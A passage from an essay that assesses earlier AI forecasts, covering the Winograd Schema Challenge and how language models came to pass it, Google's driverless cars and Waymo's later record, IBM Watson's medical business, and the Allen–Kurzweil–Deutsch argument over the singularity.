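The only contest took place in July 2016 at a large AI conference. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that six systems entered and none got past the first round, so none reached the actual Winograd schemas. The first round had 60 pronoun problems from existing texts, which are easier to collect than matched pairs. The best system got 58%. Most of the others contained only the knowledge needed for the published examples and did no better than chance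 on new ones, according to Kocijan and colleagues.

Researchers continued to test their systems on a public set of 273 schema sentences, most of which Davis had written in the summer of 2010 at a rate of about three schemas an hour. The survey by Kocijan and colleagues gives these results:

| Year | System | Score on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Neural network trained partly on causes and effects | 52.8% |
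| 2018 | Hand-written rules and web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Small language model | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, a larger language model | 70.7% |
| 2019 (May) | BERT, with extra training on pronouns | 72.5% |
| 2019 (November) | RoBERTa, with extra training on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3% |

People got 92.1% on 143 of these sentences in one study, so the best systems had nearly caught up.

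### How predicting words solved the schemas

All the systems from the third row down were language models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned to predict the next word of a text, while BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words. Their original training did not focus on pronouns.

There is a simple way to put the question to a model that predicts the next word. A researcher replaces the pronoun with each candidate, which gives "because the trophy is too big" and "because the suitcase is too big". The model gives every word a probability based on the words before it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence:

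P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The program then picks the more probable version. Suppose a model gives "big" a probability of 0.3 after "because the trophy is too" and 0.1 after "because the suitcase is too", and gives "small" 0.02 and 0.4. If everything else is equal, it will choose the trophy for "big" and the suitcase for "small". (These numbers are invented.)

A model could hardly get such scores by counting phrases, because few people write about trophies that don't fit into suitcases except when discussing this test. But Levesque and colleagues had mostly thought of statistical methods as counting. When they worried that a schema was too easy, they compared the number of Google results for different phrases.

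A neural network is more useful because it represents each word as a list of numbers, and training tends to give similar lists to words that people use in similar ways. The network can therefore use what it learns from sentences about sofas and doorways, or feet and shoes, in sentences about trophies. People often explain in writing why something didn't fit, and a network can't predict the ends of those sentences well unless it learns some of the relationship between size and fitting.

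Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis, Morgenstern and Marcus, now call the Google counts "much too simple a notion" of frequency. In 2011, Norvig found the same mistake in Chomsky's argument. In both cases, people knew that simple statistics failed and were too quick to doubt what better statistics could do.

### How much came from flaws in the questions

Some schemas were easier than Davis intended. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People repair roofs and remove fallen trees, so a program can answer from these associations without following the story. Annotators in a 2018 study found 37 such sentences among the 273.

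The 37 sentences that can be solved by association are too few to explain RoBERTa's score of 90.1%. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the other 236 would score about 57%. RoBERTa got 246 right in total, so it got at least 209 of the 236 harder sentences right, or 89%.

Other flaws are harder to measure. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues changed the task format, the training and the marking, and scores dropped significantly. They attributed the earlier, higher scores to lenient marking, clues in the sentences, and knowledge that leaked in from the training data. Marking the two halves of a schema separately was lenient because a model that got 90% of the sentences right may have got both halves right in only 80% of the pairs. The schemas had also been on the web for years, so some may have been in the models' training data.

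But Kocijan and colleagues point out that Elazar and colleagues studied models with extra training on similar questions. GPT-3 had no such training and did almost as well as RoBERTa, so tricks learned from practice questions probably don't account for most of the gain. Leaked answers could still have helped GPT-3, and nobody has a good estimate of how much.

The Allen Institute for AI tried to fix these problems with WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 questions. Crowd workers wrote the sentences. To filter them, the researchers used RoBERTa to turn each question into a list of numbers, trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, and threw out questions that more than 75% of the classifiers got right. If a simple classifier can find the answer from such a list, the question probably contains an accidental clue.

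The filter left 12,282 questions. RoBERTa got 79.1% on WinoGrande, compared with 94% for people, so the new test was harder for a while. By 2021 a larger model had reached about 91%.

Many of the new questions were also worse than Davis's. In one, the reader has to decide whether the tables or the tablecloths were square, just after reading about "round tables" and a "square tablecloth". The filter often removed one half of a pair and kept the other, and Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the surviving questions had no partner. Unpaired questions lack the main protection of the trophy schema, because a rule that ignores the special word can get much more than half of them right.

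### Whether passing showed understanding

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the test was easy for people and easy to mark, but did not adequately measure common-sense reasoning. They admitted they had been wrong to assume that a computer must resolve pronouns the way people do. They still saw little evidence that language models could reason consistently well. GPT-3 had failed on an example from a 1972 thesis about children's stories, and models that chose the right answer to a schema often couldn't pick the right explanation for it.

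This is better described as a correction than as moving the goalposts, even though Davis and Morgenstern had argued in 2012 that passing would be strong evidence of something like thinking. GPT-3 had scored 88%, but they had separate evidence that it made elementary mistakes, so a system could do well on the test without reliable common sense. They also wrote that success on the trophy sentence was "not even guaranteed to be progress" towards solving the larger problem. That now looks too pessimistic, because developers got much better reasoning out of later models that also began by learning to predict text.

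Marcus was still criticizing deep learning in 2022, when he argued in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that it is at its best "when all we need are rough-ready results". He repeated the complaint in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. This emphasis on reliability differs from his 2012 criticism, because a model can often get causes and inferences right and still be too unreliable to trust.

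Researchers can check reliability by changing a question slightly and asking it again, much as Levesque did by swapping one word. In *Humanity's First Exam*, which used this method, the best models of late 2026 were consistently right on most of the text-only questions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, was much less consistent. "Rough-ready" fairly describes the cheaper model, but it no longer fits the best models on short written questions. Such an exam is weaker evidence about long tasks, where one early mistake can spoil the rest.

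### Judging the prediction and the theory

Levesque and colleagues were right that the test was hard. It went unsolved for about eight years, and in the 2016 contest, programs designed for the task barely beat guessing.

Levesque and colleagues were wrong about the most likely way to pass the test. A program that Arpit Sharma described in 2019 shows why the knowledge-based approach stalled. It solved 84.2% of the schemas when people prepared the sentences and background facts by hand, but fewer than half when software processed the sentences. The logic worked fairly well, but nobody had a good way to get ordinary language and enough facts into it. Language models avoided this problem by learning from ordinary text. Levesque and colleagues had allowed for that possibility, so their forecast was wrong but not especially confident.

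The theory behind the forecast is harder to grade. If it means that a program needs facts written in a formal language and explicit rules for using them, the success of language models refuted it. A weaker version, that a program must somehow account for how an object's size affects whether it fits somewhere, is probably true. But almost any successful program would confirm it, and it gives no reason to prefer logic to statistics.

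Kocijan and colleagues say that Hofstadter turned out to be correct. He was right that a program could pass without general understanding, which the test's designers did not foresee. But he expected it to rely on clever tricks that would be useless for anything else, which was wrong at least for GPT-3, a general system that could also write stories and answer questions.

Marcus described the neural networks of 2012 accurately, and he was careful to write only that they were "likely to face challenges" with abstract ideas. But his list was a poor guide to what deep learning could become. GPT-4 could explain why a picture was funny, which involves causes and what objects are for, and GPT-6.2 Astra rarely made mistakes with the mathematics and symbols in *Humanity's First Exam*. Marcus has a partial defence, since many current systems also run computer programs and search the web, which is closer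 to the mixture of techniques he recommended. However, a neural network usually writes those programs and determines when to use them.

Norvig's side of the dispute with Chomsky has held up better on engineering. Modern language models have no built-in grammar, yet they produce grammatical sentences, including ones nobody has written before. Chomsky's point about explanation still holds. GPT-3 trained on about half a trillion words, vastly more than any child hears, so its success doesn't explain how children learn language from so few.

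## Driverless cars and IBM's Watson: forecasts drawn from demonstrations

Karpathy and the designers of the Winograd test reasoned from what computers could not do, and they underestimated what better training would achieve. In the same years, Google and IBM were too optimistic because they extrapolated from recent demonstrations. Google's cars had driven themselves through ordinary traffic, and IBM's Watson had beaten two champions of a television quiz. Both demonstrations were genuine, but Google's driverless service reached the public years later than forecast, and IBM's medical business failed.

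### What Google's cars had done by 2012

Google revealed its driverless car project in October 2010. AP's *Google tests cars that can steer without drivers* (2010) reported that the cars had travelled 140,000 miles on California roads, always with a backup driver at the wheel. According to The Next Web's *Google has self-driving cars… Self-driving cars!* (2010), they carried video cameras, radar and a laser range finder, and used maps that Google had made with manually driven cars.

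The laser range finder, or lidar, sends out pulses of light and times their return to measure how far away objects are. Many pulses give a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. The software matched this picture to the stored map to find the car's exact position. Anything in the picture but not on the map was probably a vehicle, a person or some other obstacle. The software then predicted where these objects would go and chose a path around them.

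This design avoided much of what machine vision did badly in 2010. People had already driven the streets and recorded where the lanes and traffic lights were, so the car didn't have to work these out for itself. The demonstration therefore showed that a computer could drive on mapped roads with somebody ready to take over. Carnegie Mellon (2010) reported that the cars had driven just over 1,000 miles with no human intervention, which is a more revealing figure than the 140,000 miles.

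By August 2012, Google's self-driving cars had driven 300,000 miles under computer control without an accident, according to *The self-driving car logs more miles on new wheels* (Urmson, 2012). Chris Urmson, the project's engineering lead, wrote that there was "still a long road ahead". The cars had yet to master snow and temporary construction signals, and staff would stay in the driver's seat.

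### Brin's five years

On 25 September 2012, California's governor visited Google's headquarters to sign a law on testing self-driving cars. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said that "you can count on one hand the number of years" before people could experience the technology, as Mountain View Voice (2012) reported. He expected many Google employees to test the cars within a year and the general public to get them several years after that.

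Other outlets quoted Brin as saying "ordinary people" instead of "people". eTeknix's *Robot Cars Will Fill the Roads Within 5 Years Says Google Co-Founder* turned the remark into a much bolder forecast than Brin made. The fair test of his remark is whether members of the public could ride in a self-driving car by September 2017. At the same event, Brin also forecast, without giving a date, that the cars would be "far safer" than those driven by people, according to MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012).

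The mileage was weak support for either forecast. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, later published figures that imply about four crashes per million miles for human drivers in the cities where Google's successor company operates, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. At that rate, an average driver would expect 1.2 crashes in 300,000 miles. If crashes occur independently, that driver would have a chance of e^(−1.2), or 30%, of having none, even without a second person ready to take over.

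Crashes that seriously injure or kill somebody are much rarer, at about 0.21 per million miles for human drivers in these cities. To be 95% confident that a car does no worse, a tester needs about 14 million miles without such a crash (roughly 3 divided by the crash rate). Google had added about 160,000 miles in the 22 months before August 2012. At that pace, the test would have taken around 160 years.

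Some people close to the project were more cautious. Robohub's *Google’ self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010) reports that Sebastian Thrun, the project's leader, thought deployment was more than eight years away. This second-hand summary may not be in Thrun's own words, but the estimate was more accurate than Brin's.

### From one passenger to half a million rides a week

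In 2012 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode in the driver's seat of a car from Google's self-driving project, which became the company Waymo in 2016. A test driver and a police escort accompanied him (Waymo, *On the road with self-driving car user number one*, 2016). On 20 October 2015 he rode alone through residential streets in Austin, Texas, in what Waymo (2023) calls the first fully autonomous ride with no human driver.

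Mahan was an invited guest. In April 2017 Waymo began giving rides to selected members of the public in Phoenix, with a test driver in the car. From summer 2019 a few hundred selected customers got rides without a test driver, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). Waymo opened the driverless service to the general public in October 2020 (Waymo, 2020), eight years after Brin spoke.

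A service that anyone could use with nobody at the wheel arrived three years later than Brin forecast. His forecast came true on time only if rides with a test driver count, which is too generous because Google staff had been riding that way since before 2012.

Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*) with roughly 4,000 vehicles (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Hong (2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*) counts 15 US cities, while Aguilar Prieto (2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*) counts 13 operating areas. The company is still too optimistic about dates. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026, about twice the present number.

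Waymo also still uses remote staff, who helped stopped cars in California about four times per 100 rides in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The service works but is not yet profitable. The division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the same quarter.

Several large competitors gave up. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver behind the wheel. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen had funded, closed in 2022. General Motors stopped funding robotaxis at its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. A year earlier, California had suspended Cruise's permits because one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into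 its path.

### Safer than people, except where nobody has measured

Brin's undated forecast about safety has done better. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver, up to June 2026. The cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. They had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody, which works out at about three where human drivers would have had about 58.

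The company did this analysis itself, but an independent one supports it. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Firms had to report scrapes that most people would never mention to the police, so the researchers first removed incidents too minor for a fair comparison. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In San Francisco they had only 35% fewer crashes overall, and in Austin they had 4% more, though the Austin sample was small.

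Deaths are too rare to judge separately. American drivers kill roughly one person per 80 million miles, so 271 million miles would normally include only three or four deaths. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software also changes constantly, so older versions drove many of the miles.

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have had the most trouble lately. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after more than a dozen incidents in which cars entered closed construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). It changed the software and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. On 5 November three cars drove into a closed section of a freeway south of San Francisco. California barred Waymo from freeways six days later, and the company paused its freeway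 rides nationwide. Nobody was hurt. Urmson had named construction signals as unfinished work fourteen years earlier.

### How Watson won

Watson played Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful contestants in the history of *Jeopardy!*, in a match broadcast from 14 to 16 February 2011. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

David Ferrucci and his colleagues at IBM had described the system the year before in *Building Watson*. Given a clue such as "This Polish-born physicist won Nobel Prizes in two sciences" (an invented example), Watson first analysed the grammar to work out what kind of answer was needed, in this case a person. It then searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, news articles and other texts, and took names and titles from the results as candidate answers. For this clue, the candidates might include Marie Curie, Pierre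 Curie and Linus Pauling.

More than fifty scoring programs then assessed the candidates. One might check whether the candidate was a physicist, another whether the dates fitted, and another how closely a passage about the candidate matched the words of the clue. Watson combined the scores into an estimated probability that the candidate was correct:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

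Each *x* is a score, and each *w* is the weight given to that score. IBM's researchers set the weights by training on old *Jeopardy!* clues with known answers. If the best candidate's probability was high enough, Watson pressed the buzzer.

*Jeopardy!* suited this design. IBM's Jennifer Chu-Carroll and James Fan found that about 95% of its answers were titles of Wikipedia articles, so Watson's collection nearly always contained the right answer as a short phrase. Players also don't have to answer every clue. Ferrucci's team calculated that winning contestants typically answered only 40% to 50% of the clues and got 85% to 95% of those right.

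Watson's mistakes could be strange when it had to answer. The final clue of the first game asked for a US city whose two largest airports are named after a hero and a battle of the Second World War. Watson answered Toronto instead of Chicago. Its confidence was low, and it lost little because it had bet only $947. A patient would be less protected from a bad guess.

### IBM's medical business

On 17 February 2011, the day after the last broadcast, IBM announced that it would adapt Watson for medicine with Nuance, a speech-recognition company, and that it expected the first commercial products in 18 to 24 months. It announced commercial products in February 2013, with the insurer WellPoint and the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre in New York. The partners had changed, but IBM was roughly right about when it would have something to sell, which was all it had forecast.

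The larger promise was that Watson would help doctors choose better treatments. In October 2013 IBM and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced that Watson would support the hospital's campaign to end cancer, beginning with leukaemia. By the time University of Texas auditors reviewed the project in 2016, it had cost about $62 million, and doctors were not using it to treat patients. MD Anderson had switched to a new medical records system, and nobody had made the Watson program work with it. The auditors mainly criticised how the hospital had bought and managed the project, and stressed that they were not judging the technology.

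Evidence about the technology came from Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. Doctors had trained the system on at most a few hundred invented cases for each type of cancer. In a 2019 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, Eliza Strickland collected studies of how often Watson agreed with specialists. Watson agreed with them for 93% of breast cancer patients at a hospital in India, but for only 49% of colon cancer patients at one in South Korea. Even high agreement would not show that patients did better, because a doctor who already knows the right treatment gains little from having it confirmed.

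In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its health business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm, reportedly for about $1 billion. IBM had spent roughly $4 billion on the companies it bought to build the business.

### Language models inherit the task

Language models later did much of what IBM had promised, without Watson's search and scoring programs. In December 2022 Google's Med-PaLM scored 67.6% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. By 2025 the best models scored above 95%.

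These scores are demonstrations too, and controlled studies show that results can be much worse when people use the models. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. They randomly assigned people to use one of three language models or their usual sources. The models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than the comparison group. Users often left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's reply. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now out of date, but a better model can't fix every such failure, since the patient still has to decide what to do with the answer.

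A system built around the way clinicians work did better. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that checks a clinician's notes during the visit and warns the clinician only if something looks wrong. They compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The two groups' patients did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better, so the study is stronger evidence of fewer errors than of better health.

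### Why one delay ended and the other did not

Google's cars already handled ordinary driving in 2010. "We've had almost driverless technology for a decade," the engineer Nathaniel Fairfield said in EEDesignIt's *Google’s driverless car transports blind man*. The remaining work was on the many unusual situations. At half a million rides a week, a fault that affects one ride in 100,000 occurs about five times a week. Engineers can't list all such faults in advance, so they have to drive enough miles to find them, fix the software and check that the fix hasn't caused new ones.

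Brin seems to have expected engineering problems that are more predictable than a badly marked construction zone. According to *Google's Sergey Brin* (2012), a news story reposted on a blog, he said Google would focus on better sensors and on coping with hardware failures.

Regulation explains less of the delay. The California law that Brin was celebrating required a person at the wheel, but Texas and Arizona were more permissive. Mahan rode alone in Texas in 2015, and Waymo still took another five years to open a driverless service to everyone. Liability probably mattered more. If a driverless car hurts somebody, its operator can't blame a driver, and Cruise lost its permits after one crash. Companies therefore have good reason to gather far more evidence than they need for a demonstration before they open a service.

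IBM had fewer obstacles of this sort. It sold Watson for Oncology as advice, which left the doctor responsible, and it did not first have to prove in a trial that the product helped patients live longer, so hospitals could buy it long before it was good enough. Watson also had problems in everyday cases, where it had to read untidy notes and choose between treatments on which experts disagreed. *Jeopardy!* had supplied thousands of clues with agreed answers, but cancer medicine had no equivalent. More testing would have revealed more of Watson's errors but not how to fix them.

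This also affects how much credit the original forecasts deserve for the later successes. Waymo replaced much of its software as neural networks improved, but its cars still use lidar, radar, cameras and detailed maps. Someone who studied the 2010 car would have learned something about how the 2020 service would work, but studying Watson would have taught them little about the models that answer medical questions now, because those came from training networks to predict text.

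### Right about the direction, wrong about the date

Brin's defenders can say he was right about everything important. Driverless cars arrived, they seem to be safer, and the company he expected built them. His three-year error is also small compared with the fifty-year spread in experts' predicted dates for human-level AI.

The defence is partly fair, but the date was a large part of Brin's claim. Few people in 2012 thought driverless cars were impossible, so a forecast that they would come eventually would have been of little use. The timing also mattered to anyone who had to plan around it. In 2015 Urmson suggested that people might be able to buy a self-driving car in about four years, while most car executives thought it would take a decade or more, according to Fortune (2015). The executives were closer, since a car that drives itself everywhere without supervision still does not exist,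 and the systems widely on sale need an attentive driver.

The date Brin forecast was wrong, though not by much, and his forecast about safety looks right for city streets. His reasoning was weaker than his forecasts, because the test miles were good evidence that the approach could work but not of when it would be safe without a driver.

The same defence works for IBM only if its forecast is read as one about computers in general. The Nairobi study found that computers can now help doctors avoid mistakes. But IBM was selling a particular system, and buying that system in 2013 did not give a hospital a language model twelve years later. IBM met its date for a first product but failed to deliver the medical benefit. Its reasoning was also poor, because Watson's skill at finding short answers in print was weak evidence that it could choose a treatment for a patient whose case was not described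 in any book.

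## Allen, Greaves and Deutsch: a theory of the mind must come first

On 12 October 2011, eight months after Watson won at *Jeopardy!*, MIT Technology Review published "The Singularity Isn't Near", by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist at Allen's company Vulcan. They argued that machines were nowhere near overtaking people. The title is a reply to Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In his essay "Creative Blocks", published a year later, the Oxford physicist David Deutsch also blamed the state of AI on a missing theory.

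Allen, Greaves and Deutsch thought somebody would have to understand how minds work before anyone could build one, though none of them thought AI was impossible. Allen and Greaves wanted a science of cognition, while Deutsch wanted better philosophy.

### The argument of Allen and Greaves

The singularity, in their article, is the point at which ever-smarter machines outrun all human abilities. Kurzweil expected it around 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the case against that date into many small steps, which come down to four premises:

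1. The singularity requires much better software as well as faster hardware.
2. Nobody can write that software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition.
3. Understanding of this kind doesn't grow exponentially, as computing power does.
4. It tends to slow down, because each discovery about the brain reveals more that needs explaining. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake.

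The first premise is hard to dispute, since a faster computer makes a chess program better only at chess.

Most of the argument depends on the second. Allen and Greaves thought that science was "just scraping the surface" of the understanding required, according to extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post presenting both sides. They considered two ways around the problem. One was whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain without understanding it. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts their reply that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy wouldn't be enough to simulate its flight, because a programmer would also need to know how the parts work together.

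The other way was to build AI from scratch, but Allen and Greaves pointed out that existing programs were brittle. A medical program might contain immense detail about the human body and still be unable to work out that a tightrope walker has good balance. They wrote that people acquire general knowledge first and then specialise, whereas AI researchers had mostly built specialised systems and tried to combine them. They expected a solution to require many more discoveries, including "some new Nobel-quality theories".

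They supported the third premise with the history of science. In the extracts reprinted in *Existential risk from AI*, they describe slow laboratory work with occasional sudden insights that nobody can schedule, and give neuroscience, nuclear fusion and cancer research as examples. They supported the fourth with an observation about the brain, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), that scientists find more variation among neurons the more closely they look.

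Allen and Greaves concluded that at the end of the century people would "still be wondering if the singularity is near", but they allowed that unforeseen breakthroughs could bring it by 2045.

That exception weakens their argument more than they seem to have noticed. If nobody can predict when breakthroughs will happen, nobody can be confident that they won't happen soon, so unpredictability is as good a reason to doubt a forecast of ninety years as it is to doubt Kurzweil's date. AI Impacts makes a related criticism, that Allen and Greaves never measured how fast the two fields were moving or how far they had to go, so they can't get a date from "slow" and "far".

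Other readers attacked the second premise. The day after the article came out, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) replied that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. Cannon had brain scans in mind, which was the wrong technology, but he attacked the right premise.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine on 19 October. He complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book and had cited only a 2001 essay, according to the opening reprinted in *Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011).

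The essay was about what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technology improves exponentially and that the rate of improvement also rises. It contains the forecast that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. The arithmetic is simple if the rate doubles every decade. Ten years at twice the starting rate are worth 20 years, the next ten are worth 40, and so on:

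10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2¹⁰) = 20,460 years

Allen and Greaves had objected that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns was not a law of physics and could stop holding. Kurzweil compared it to the laws that describe a gas, whose overall behaviour is very predictable even though nobody can say where one molecule will go. He thought the overall trend in technology was similarly predictable, even though individual inventions were not. He added that a trend can outlive the technology behind it. For example, when engineers reached the limit of shrinking vacuum tubes in the 1950s, the pressure to find something better led to transistors.

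Kurzweil's comparison with a gas is weak. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from assumptions about its molecules, but Kurzweil had no such derivation for technology, only a series of past successes. His point about vacuum tubes is better, but it concerns hardware, and Allen and Greaves's main complaint was about software.

Software can improve exponentially too. Kurzweil cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms by a factor of 43,000, which together made it 43 million times faster. But programmers already knew how to solve the planning problem in 1988, whereas in 2011 nobody knew how to write a program with general knowledge of the world.

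Kurzweil's most interesting argument was about DNA. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 800 million bytes, which he thought would compress to about 50 million because much of it repeats. The brain has about 100 trillion connections among 86 billion neurons. Identifying one neuron takes about 36 bits, so a list of where every connection leads would take about 450 trillion bytes, nine million times the size of the compressed genome. The genome therefore can't contain a separate plan for every circuit. Kurzweil concluded that the brain must repeat a few designs many times, including about a billion similar pattern-recognisers in the cortex, and that its design was simple enough for people to work out.

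The biologist PZ Myers had already objected to this argument in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). He agreed that the cortex repeats similar elements, but wrote that each neuron is also "as unique as a snowflake", and that the differences matter and are not encoded in the genome. Allen and Greaves had also written that evolution and the environment together refined each circuit. The size of the genome limits only what evolution contributed.

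Kurzweil answered that experience does add a great deal of information, but that AI systems can learn from experience too. This turned out to describe deep learning well. In 2023 Karpathy, who wrote the post about Obama and the scale, released a program that trains a small language model, with about 300 lines of code for the network and 300 for the training. The program relies on large software libraries, but it is still tiny compared with the 124 million parameters it sets by learning from text.

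Kurzweil also remarked that much of AI "has progressed without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". If that was true, there was already evidence against the second premise in 2011. He didn't pursue the point, because he wanted to learn from the brain too. He planned to study how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, then use what he found to design AI.

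### Kurzweil's dates and record

Kurzweil has kept the same two dates for more than twenty years, 2029 for the Turing test and 2045 for the singularity.

Kurzweil's first predicted date is unusually easy to check because, as *Halfway to the Singularity* notes, he fixed the rules in 2002 for a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, and the computer has to fool at least two judges. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges talk to GPT-4.5 and a person for five minutes, and the judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Two hours with a determined judge is a much harder test, and Kurzweil has three years left to win the bet.

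The meaning of the second date, 2045, has changed. In 2011, according to Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, it was the year computer intelligence would exceed all of humanity's a billion times over. In the publisher's description of Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, people will connect their brains to AI by 2045 and become a million times more intelligent. Anyone grading the forecast in 2045 will have to choose between these two events.

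Kurzweil often cites his record as a reason to trust the dates. In 2010 he reviewed the 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012) reports that he rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant the prediction came true in 2010 or 2011. He counted self-driving cars among the three failures but protested that Google's cars had by then driven over 200,000 miles.

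Stuart Armstrong, whose work with Kaj Sotala supplied much of the grading method used here, got a very different result when he asked independent volunteers to grade the same book's forecasts for 2009, which he divided into 172 statements. They rated a little over 40% true or mostly true and a slightly larger share false or mostly false. When Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's forecasts for 2019, about a quarter were rated true or mostly true and two-thirds false or mostly false.

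Forty per cent may be a respectable score for specific predictions made ten years ahead, but it is about half of the 86% that Kurzweil gave himself. His accuracy also fell between the predictions for 2009 and those for 2019, which matters because the forecast for 2029 was made even further ahead. His record is therefore a poor reason to believe the 2029 forecast, and recent AI is a much better one.

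### Deutsch: nobody knows what to program

Deutsch thought that AGI had to be possible because any physical process, including whatever a brain does, can in principle run as a program on a general-purpose computer. But in the abridged essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) reposted, he wrote that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. Readers disagreed in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, on the forum LessWrong, and one cited programs that reason with probabilities as an important advance. Deutsch would have put those programs in a different category from AGI, along with chess programs and search engines.

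Deutsch thought the ability to create new explanations sets people apart. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he argued that people guess at an explanation, look for what is wrong with it, and replace it with a better guess, rather than deriving theories from observations. One of his examples was the calendar. People in the 1990s had seen thousands of dates that began with 19 and hardly any that began with 20, but they didn't expect the pattern to continue in 2000, because they knew why the digits were there.

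Deutsch concluded that no program that turns experience or rewards into behaviour can be an AGI, however good it gets. He said that hoping for AGI without understanding in detail how it works is like hoping skyscrapers will learn to fly if people build them tall enough. He thought the problem belonged to philosophy and that neither computer science nor neurophysiology would solve it. Allen and Greaves were less strict and would have accepted a good enough theory from any of these fields.

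Deutsch gave no date, and he wasn't a pessimist. He reasoned from DNA, much as Kurzweil did. Humans can create explanations and apes can't, so he concluded that the difference must lie in the few genes they don't share, and that "just a single idea" might be all that is missing. The argument assumes that the human ability is different in kind from anything apes have. But a small genetic change could also produce a brain with much the same design as a chimpanzee's and about three times the size, and size would then explain more of the difference than Deutsch allowed.

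### What brain science achieved

If the second premise were true, AI would have had to wait for neuroscience. Neuroscientists have made real progress since 2011, but they have not produced the theory that Allen and Greaves wanted.

The most ambitious attempt was the European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013. Its first director, Henry Markram, had suggested in 2009 that a whole human brain could be simulated within ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management, and the project dropped the simulation as its central goal. By the time it ended in September 2023, it had spent about €600 million and produced detailed brain atlases and a shared computing platform, but it had not simulated a human brain.

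Brain mapping went better. In October 2024 the international group FlyWire published the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. In April 2025 another group mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about the size of a grain of sand, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The group also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. Much of this work took place at the Allen Institute, which Paul Allen founded in 2003.

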